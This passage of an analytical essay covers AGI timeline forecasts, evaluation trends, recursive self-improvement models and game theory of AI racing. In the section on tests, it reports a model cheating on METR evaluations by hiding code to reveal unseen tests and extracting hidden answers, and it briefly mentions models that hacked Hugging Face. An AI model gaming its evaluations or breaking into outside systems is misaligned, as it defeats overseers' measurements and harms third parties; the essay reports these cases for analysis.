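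In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of setting the threshold. The one they prefer is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so a simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The number of doublings left is

log₂((*u*₁ − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

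where *u*₀ is today's uplift and *u*₁ is the uplift an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the automated coder's, and five months for the doubling time. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to about May 2028.

The inputs are rough, and changing them changes the forecast. If today's uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030. If today's uplift is 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, as he infers from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it gives late 2027. He suspects that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, though this would distort the estimated doubling time only if the bias were growing.

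The third method uses revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess what revenue would accompany an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. I would discount that agreement somewhat, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the inputs.

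The authors also use their own judgement to adjust the model's output. For example, Brendan Halstead got from the model a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% to allow for limitations the model might leave out.

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April they had moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because of METR's revised tasks, strong results from new models, and shorter estimates of the doubling time, which had previously been 5.5 months. In August they moved the dates only slightly closer.

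In November, METR published a study of Anthropic. METR's staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to unreleased results, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

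Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the study within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Before the study, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

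This is a large change to base mostly on one study of one company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, citing confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR also warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration. But further automation could make METR's estimate too low, and METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

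### Asking experts

Survey respondents can weigh anything they know, including obstacles that a model leaves out. But relying on their forecasts assumes that people who understand AI can also predict its progress, which is a separate skill.

The AI Impacts survey has the largest sample of researchers. For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that about 10% replied and that the analysis includes 1,580 of them. They gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. The even-odds date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

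In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued undisrupted.

AI Impacts didn't publish the latest results until September 2026, and the answers predate every model in the horizon table except GPT-4. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a more balanced sample asked the same question today would probably give an earlier date.

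The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveys the same experts repeatedly over three years in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. The institute compares their answers with those of about 60 superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

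The panel made its latest AGI forecast in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

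The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

News reports can easily drop the "if" from a forecast that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. If the chance of it arriving before 2100 is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

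The forecast is also about what panelists will say, which can differ from what they believe now. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in an earlier report and issued a correction after readers noticed, according to comments on its announcement of the panel.

In the near term, the panel expected much slower growth than METR's recent trend. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours.

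### Pooling forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answer to a question and revise the forecast as news comes in. It combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores forecasters once the answer is known. This approach mainly assumes that individual errors partly cancel out. Its frequent updates are an advantage over a survey that takes 21 months to appear.

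Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026 included forecasts for two AI milestones, neither of which requires AI to do a person's job. The forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The criteria combine a conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a model car.

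Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may not do as well at predicting AI progress. Most ordinary questions have an answer within months, so forecasters learn from their mistakes, but nobody can yet score a prediction for 2032. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar problem with specialized AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best people on conventional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first.

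### Definitions and real disagreement

The table lists the forecasts by date. Scott Alexander's comes from Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, assuming no major deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | mid-2028 |
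| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
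| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Same as the superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

AI Impacts' two dates came from the same pool of researchers, so the 56 years between them can't reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. Forecasts for AGI are much earlier when the definition is looser. In the poll of 103 researchers that Playtech.ro reported, AI only had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, and two-thirds of the researchers said that it already did or would within five years.

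The forecasts assume different conditions, which widens the gap further. The AI Futures forecasters assume that companies go about as fast as they technically can. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might delay AGI, and their definition of AGI adds limits on cost. A panelist could agree with the AI Futures forecasters about the technology and still give a later date.

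Forecasters still disagree when they predict the same measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, so the experts expected this growth to take more than four times as long as Kokotajlo's rate implies.

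Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the panel's early questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Definitions and wording can therefore explain the gap between 2042 and 2098, but I doubt they explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Much of that second gap comes from disagreement about whether automating AI research would greatly speed up progress. METR (2025) ran a small pilot survey on this question with the Forecasting Research Institute because people who accepted the measurements of AI's research ability still disagreed about what they implied.

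The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR's study suggests that AI is already greatly speeding up work at Anthropic. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement about what is worth measuring, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly than that trend between June and October.

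Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, while METR's estimate of the acceleration comes only from Anthropic. Both findings could be right if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up research a lot while still failing at long tasks on its own. Publishing both measures for the same company would help show which explanation is correct.

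## Why is the speed of progress hard to predict?

Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the experts did no better overall than the superforecasters.

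The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years early. But a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the progress that experts expected to take five years amounted to two more problems.

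*AI 2027* erred the other way. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The schedule was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

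The 65% figure is rough, because a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The group also found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

The same forecasters can be too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about another. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as they actually did. A bad benchmark forecast doesn't necessarily discredit an AGI timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and AGI to come late, because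 they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

The median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI moved from 2026 or 2027 in early 2024 to August 2028 by July 2026. The forecast date was two or three years away in early 2024 and was still two years away in July 2026. This is roughly the pattern that a constant hazard rate would produce, where the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same for as long as the AI has not arrived.

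### When tests stop working

Forecasters can't extend a trend that nobody can measure any more. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same software. It cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking a task's rules to get a better score. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it wasn't meant to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

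| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, though it may seem the fairest choice.

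METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on OpenAI's other test results and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't be used to test whether that trend still holds. If progress had suddenly sped up that month, this measurement would not have shown it.

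Tests designed to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A forecaster who replaces them must either start again with a few data points or join two series that don't quite match. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, for example, its estimated doubling time became shorter, although most of the models were the same.

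### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its training loss measures how inaccurate those predictions are. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that particular abilities can appear much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest could add.

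Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases later that year and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is

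*p*^10.

As *p* rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises only from 0.1% to 11%. It then reaches 35% when *p* is 90% and 90% when *p* is 99%. Partial credit would have shown the improvement all along, and a forecaster could have extrapolated it.

Later work didn't settle the dispute entirely in their favour. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with more forgiving scoring, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain level. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed.

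Prediction can still work well in favourable conditions. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from trial models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth.

Those results concern models that learn mainly by predicting text. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies have published little about how the results of that training improve with scale. Outsiders therefore know least about the kind of training behind much of the recent progress.

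### How much AI speeds up its own development

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude did 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Anthropic bases the index on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

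Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic also judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That is a less dramatic acceleration than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months might suggest. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers.

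These findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly but everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but people still have to check what it produces. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

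METR's later study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Whether such a speed-up feeds on itself depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues model this with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If efficiency triples, a company needs only a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. With the number of researchers and computers fixed, a simple version of the model is

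d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*ε*

where *k* is a constant and *ε* is the strength of the feedback. It is the percentage by which new improvements come faster when efficiency is 1% higher. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *k* × *A*^(*ε* − 1).

If *ε* is below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, growth keeps getting faster even without more researchers or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

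The table shows the factor by which efficiency would grow for three values of *ε*. All three paths start at the same growth rate, which would triple efficiency every year if it stayed constant. The values of *ε* are illustrations, not estimates.

| Years | *ε* = 0.9 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 5 | 80 | 243 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 550 | 6,600 | 1.5 billion |

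After one year the three paths are almost the same. Nobody could tell them apart with current data, because published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. After five years the highest path is 36 times as high as the lowest.

With *ε* at 1.1, efficiency would become infinite after about nine years, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason why such growth is hard to reach. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because a company has to build a new model before the model can help with research. Growth can head towards infinity like this only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to make a forecast wrong.

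Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is strong enough now. In their calculation, acceleration is self-sustaining if

*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1

where *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, *x* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 comes from the past relationship between computing power and the index. They set *r* at 1, so *x* has to exceed about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

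Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI helped at all. The index rose by 16 points between then and the release of Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

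The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates the paper lists, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already exceeds it. If Claude actually only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

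METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. If it were, growth would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding researchers and computers, but the company is still adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones later. AI development could pass that threshold before any speed-up is visible, and progress can also be rapid without passing it.

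An acceleration may also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminates almost all the computing power needed for one but can't improve the other, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and software, while progress elsewhere stays slow. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise in coding scores doesn't know whether it reflects a growth spurt or faster progress limited to easily checked tasks.

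### Chips, power, money and politics

The feedback calculation holds computing power fixed, but companies have been adding it very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's total AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the power capacity of the largest data centres to grow only 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2030, from 36 to 92 gigawatts. More efficient chips and a larger share of that power for AI would close some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

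A shortage of chips or power might also make research on algorithms less productive. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. If new algorithms only help in ever larger training runs, software progress will slow when growth in computing power does. The AI Futures Project estimates that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff, it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

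The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves have not flattened so far. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve doesn't flatten in its early part either. An electricity shortage could also stop a company's expansion without slowing it first.

Politics is harder still to forecast. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Companies can also decide to stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face.

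Forecasts can affect these decisions. AI companies buy much of their computing power with investors' money, and investors act on what they expect AI to be able to do, so a forecast of fast progress can help speed it up. A warning can slow progress. Suppose forecasters convince governments that AI will take over AI research in 2027, and the governments halt large training runs for a year. When the predicted date passes, the forecasters will appear to have been wrong, although they may have been right about what would have happened without the halt.

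A forecaster who gives an unconditional date has to predict how people will respond to forecasts, including their own. Lifland and his colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much, which also makes their forecast easier to interpret. But if a major deliberate slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to judge how accurate the forecast was.

### What forecasters can predict

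Training loss is the easiest quantity to predict. If a company keeps its methods the same, it can use small trial runs to get a good estimate of the loss for a run thousands of times larger before starting that run. Total computing capacity is fairly predictable a year or two ahead, because data centres take a long time to build and outsiders can watch the construction.

Broad averages of test scores can usually be predicted several months ahead, and perhaps a year. For example, the linear trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index held up well in October 2026, but the older trend had failed after reasoning models arrived in 2024. Scores on a single test are harder to predict, even a few months ahead, because they can jump while the average rises steadily.

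Errors in a growth rate also compound. Over one year, the time horizon grows about five times as much under the shortest of METR's January estimates of its doubling time as under the longest. Over three years, it grows about a hundred times as much, 5,000-fold compared with 48-fold. That range leaves out any further acceleration from AI doing research, so a three-year forecast should have an even wider range.

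## Do short timelines make racing more likely?

Many people argue that rivals have less reason to cooperate if AGI is close. Rivals keep their word partly because they fear later retaliation, but that threat doesn't deter them if AGI will arrive next year and make the winner too strong to punish. On this view, a government should race if it expects AGI in 2027 but can be careful if it expects AGI in 2050.

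The argument that short timelines make racing more likely conflates how soon the race will end with whether anyone knows when it will end. It also assumes that the benefit of finishing first outweighs the danger that racing creates. Game theorists have treated these points separately, and in some of their models a short timeline makes restraint easier.

### Known and unknown end dates

Suppose that two developers play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier exactly ten times, and both know it. In each round, mutual care brings them 10 each, mutual racing brings them 1 each, and racing against a careful rival brings 12. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last round:

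1. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both race.
2. In round nine both know that they will race in round ten whatever happens now. Neither can reward or punish the other, so both race again.
3. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and to every earlier round back to the first.

Each developer ends up with 10 points in total, instead of the 100 it would have earned from ten careful rounds. In strict theory, a known end date rules out cooperation however distant it is, even in a game of a thousand rounds. Real people don't reason this far back. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that experienced players of such games usually cooperated until shortly before the end, which fits the common argument better than the theory does.

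An unknown end date can make cooperation possible because there is no known last round to reason back from. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows the current one. Suppose both developers follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which they are careful until one of them races, and then both race for good. Staying careful is worth 10 / (1 − *p*), while racing now is worth 12 + *p* / (1 − *p*), so staying careful is better if *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%. With these payoffs, cooperation can hold even if the game is expected to last only 1.25 rounds.

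A result called the Folk Theorem extends this to other repeated games, provided that the players care enough about the future. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, since racing in every round is still an equilibrium. The incentive to cooperate could also disappear late in a race, if a developer learns that its next model will be the decisive one.

### A race that AGI ends

In an ordinary repeated game the last round is much like the others, but the arrival of AGI could matter more than everything before it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model a race with this feature. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries choose in each round between a baseline rate of development and an accelerated one, which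 gives less priority to reducing risk. The symbols are:

- *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- *A* is the value of developing AGI first, and *B* is the value of developing it second.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline rate finishes first against an accelerating rival. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same rate, each has a 50% chance.
- *c* is the harm that each country suffers if either of them is accelerating when AGI arrives.
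- *C*, *D*, *E* and *F* are a country's earnings in a round without AGI. It earns *C* if both stay at the baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, that country earns *F* and the other earns *E*.

In the simplest version each country picks one rate and keeps it until AGI arrives. Suppose that the rival stays at the baseline. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* and brings the harm *c*, so it changes the payoff at the finish by

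(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

It also changes earnings by *F* − *C* in every round without AGI, and the expected number of such rounds is *p* / (1 − *p*). Joint restraint is an equilibrium if the two effects add up to a loss, which gives the condition in the RAND report:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

The timeline's effect depends on the other numbers. The next two examples use invented values, not estimates by Abraham and colleagues. In both, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so accelerating alone raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16.

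Suppose first that *c* is 10 and *C* − *F* is 1. Accelerating alone gains 6 in the round when AGI arrives but loses 1 in every earlier round. It is worse than restraint if there are more than six earlier rounds on average. Restraint therefore holds only if AGI is expected more than 7 rounds away, so the common argument is correct in this case.

Now suppose that *c* is 20 and *C* − *F* is −1. A country that accelerates alone loses 4 at the finish but gains 1 in every round before it. Restraint now holds only if AGI is expected in fewer than 5 rounds, because over a longer period the gains from racing can outweigh the harm at the end.

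| | Accelerating alone earns less before AGI (*C* > *F*) | Accelerating alone earns more before AGI (*F* > *C*) |
|---|---|---|
| **First-mover gain exceeds the danger** | Restraint needs a long wait | Restraint never holds |
| **Danger exceeds the first-mover gain** | Restraint always holds | Restraint needs a short wait |

The common argument therefore holds only if racing is a burden until the race ends, which is doubtful for AI companies. A company that releases better models sooner usually sells more of them, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Governments may be closer to the left-hand column, since they pay for a crash programme long before they see its benefits.

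### When nobody knows *p*

Each country in this model knows the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, but not which round it will be. Real governments don't know that chance either. If they choose a rate once and value all rounds equally, they should use the mean of the expected waits they consider possible, because total earnings before AGI grow in proportion to the wait.

The decision depends on the mean wait, so unlikely long waits carry a lot of weight. Suppose a government sees an 80% chance that AGI is 3 rounds away on average and a 20% chance that it is 30 rounds away. The mean wait is 8.4 rounds. With *c* at 10 and *C* − *F* at 1, the government should hold back, because 8.4 is above the threshold of 7, even though it is fairly confident that AGI is close. With *c* at 20 and *C* − *F* at −1, the same 20% chance is enough to make racing the better choice. Most published timelines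 have long tails like this, so a median date can be a poor guide to the decision.

How much the tail matters depends heavily on both assumptions, however. A government that can change its rate every round doesn't need to decide now what it will do in round 20. It only has to compare the chance that AGI arrives in the current round with what it would lose by racing in that round. In the example with *c* at 10, the chance of arrival in the first round is about 27%, and racing is the better choice whenever that chance is above one in seven. If its rival held back throughout, this government would race for the first six rounds. If AGI still hadn't arrived, its belief in the 3-round wait would have fallen from 80% to 30%, and it would start holding back. In most cases where AGI was in fact close, it would have arrived before then.

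Discounting the future has a similar effect. For a government that must keep one rate, a discount of only 2% a round is enough to change its best choice in this example from holding back to racing. Political leaders who expect to leave office within a few years probably discount much more.

### Retaliation

A country that fixes its rate in advance can't respond to its rival, although retaliation is what the common argument is about. Abraham and colleagues add it in a second version with a grim trigger. Both countries stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives. Rearranged, their condition for cooperation is

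*c* + (*p* / (1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the benefit of continued cooperation, which includes the harm avoided when the race ends and the higher earnings from joint restraint in every round without AGI. The right side is the extra gain from cheating for one round. As *p* approaches 1, the number of future rounds grows without limit and the condition reduces to *C* > *D*.

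In this example, each country has an incentive to cheat in the ordinary rounds, with *C* at 2, *F* at 3 and *D* at 1, and the other numbers are the same as before. If *c* is 10 and both countries fix their rates in advance, restraint never holds. With retaliation, it holds as long as AGI is expected more than about 1.6 rounds away. If *c* is 20, retaliation makes restraint hold however far away AGI is expected to be, so a *long* timeline no longer encourages racing. It did before because a country could profit from racing for years without any response.

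A round in this version is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. If that takes a month, 1.6 rounds is about seven weeks. If it takes a year, 1.6 rounds is about 19 months, and forecasts for the late 2020s start to matter a great deal. So the same arrival date can be more rounds away for rivals who watch each other closely than for rivals who don't.

The model makes some important simplifications. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* the same in every round, whatever the countries do, so acceleration affects who gets AGI but not when. If racing also made AGI arrive sooner, each decision to race would leave less time for retaliation. They also assume that the two countries agree about the benefits and risks, and that acceleration by one country is as dangerous as acceleration by both. They list these assumptions among those that later work could change.

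### Near and distant finish lines

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating future outcomes. Developers race in pairs towards a large prize and earn a smaller benefit in each round. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast, but has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out what it has earned. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

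With *s* at 1.5 and a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers take over in short races, while safe and conditionally safe developers take over in long ones. A race counts as short if the prize, divided by the number of rounds needed to win it, is much larger than the benefit of a single round.

For short races Han and colleagues derive two thresholds. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when

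*r* > 1 − 1/*s*,

but safe behaviour spreads only when

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The thresholds differ because an unsafe developer has an advantage over a safe one. If we ignore the small benefits and count the prize as 1, two safe developers expect 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers also expect half the prize each, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *r*, so each earns *s*(1 − *r*)/2 in the time a safe one earns 1/2. Setting these equal gives the first threshold. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and earns *s*(1 − *r*), while the safe one gets nothing. If half of all rivals are safe, unsafe developers therefore average ¾ × *s*(1 − *r*) and safe ones average ¼, and setting these equal gives the second threshold.

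With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the chance of a setback is below 33%, racing is better for the developers as a group. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though all of them would be better off being careful, so regulation would help. Above 78%, they become careful without being forced to.

Adding conditionally safe developers doesn't change the overall result in a short race. By the time they respond to an unsafe rival, it has already gained a lead, and they can't catch up by matching its speed. This supports the common argument without assuming that anyone uses backward induction.

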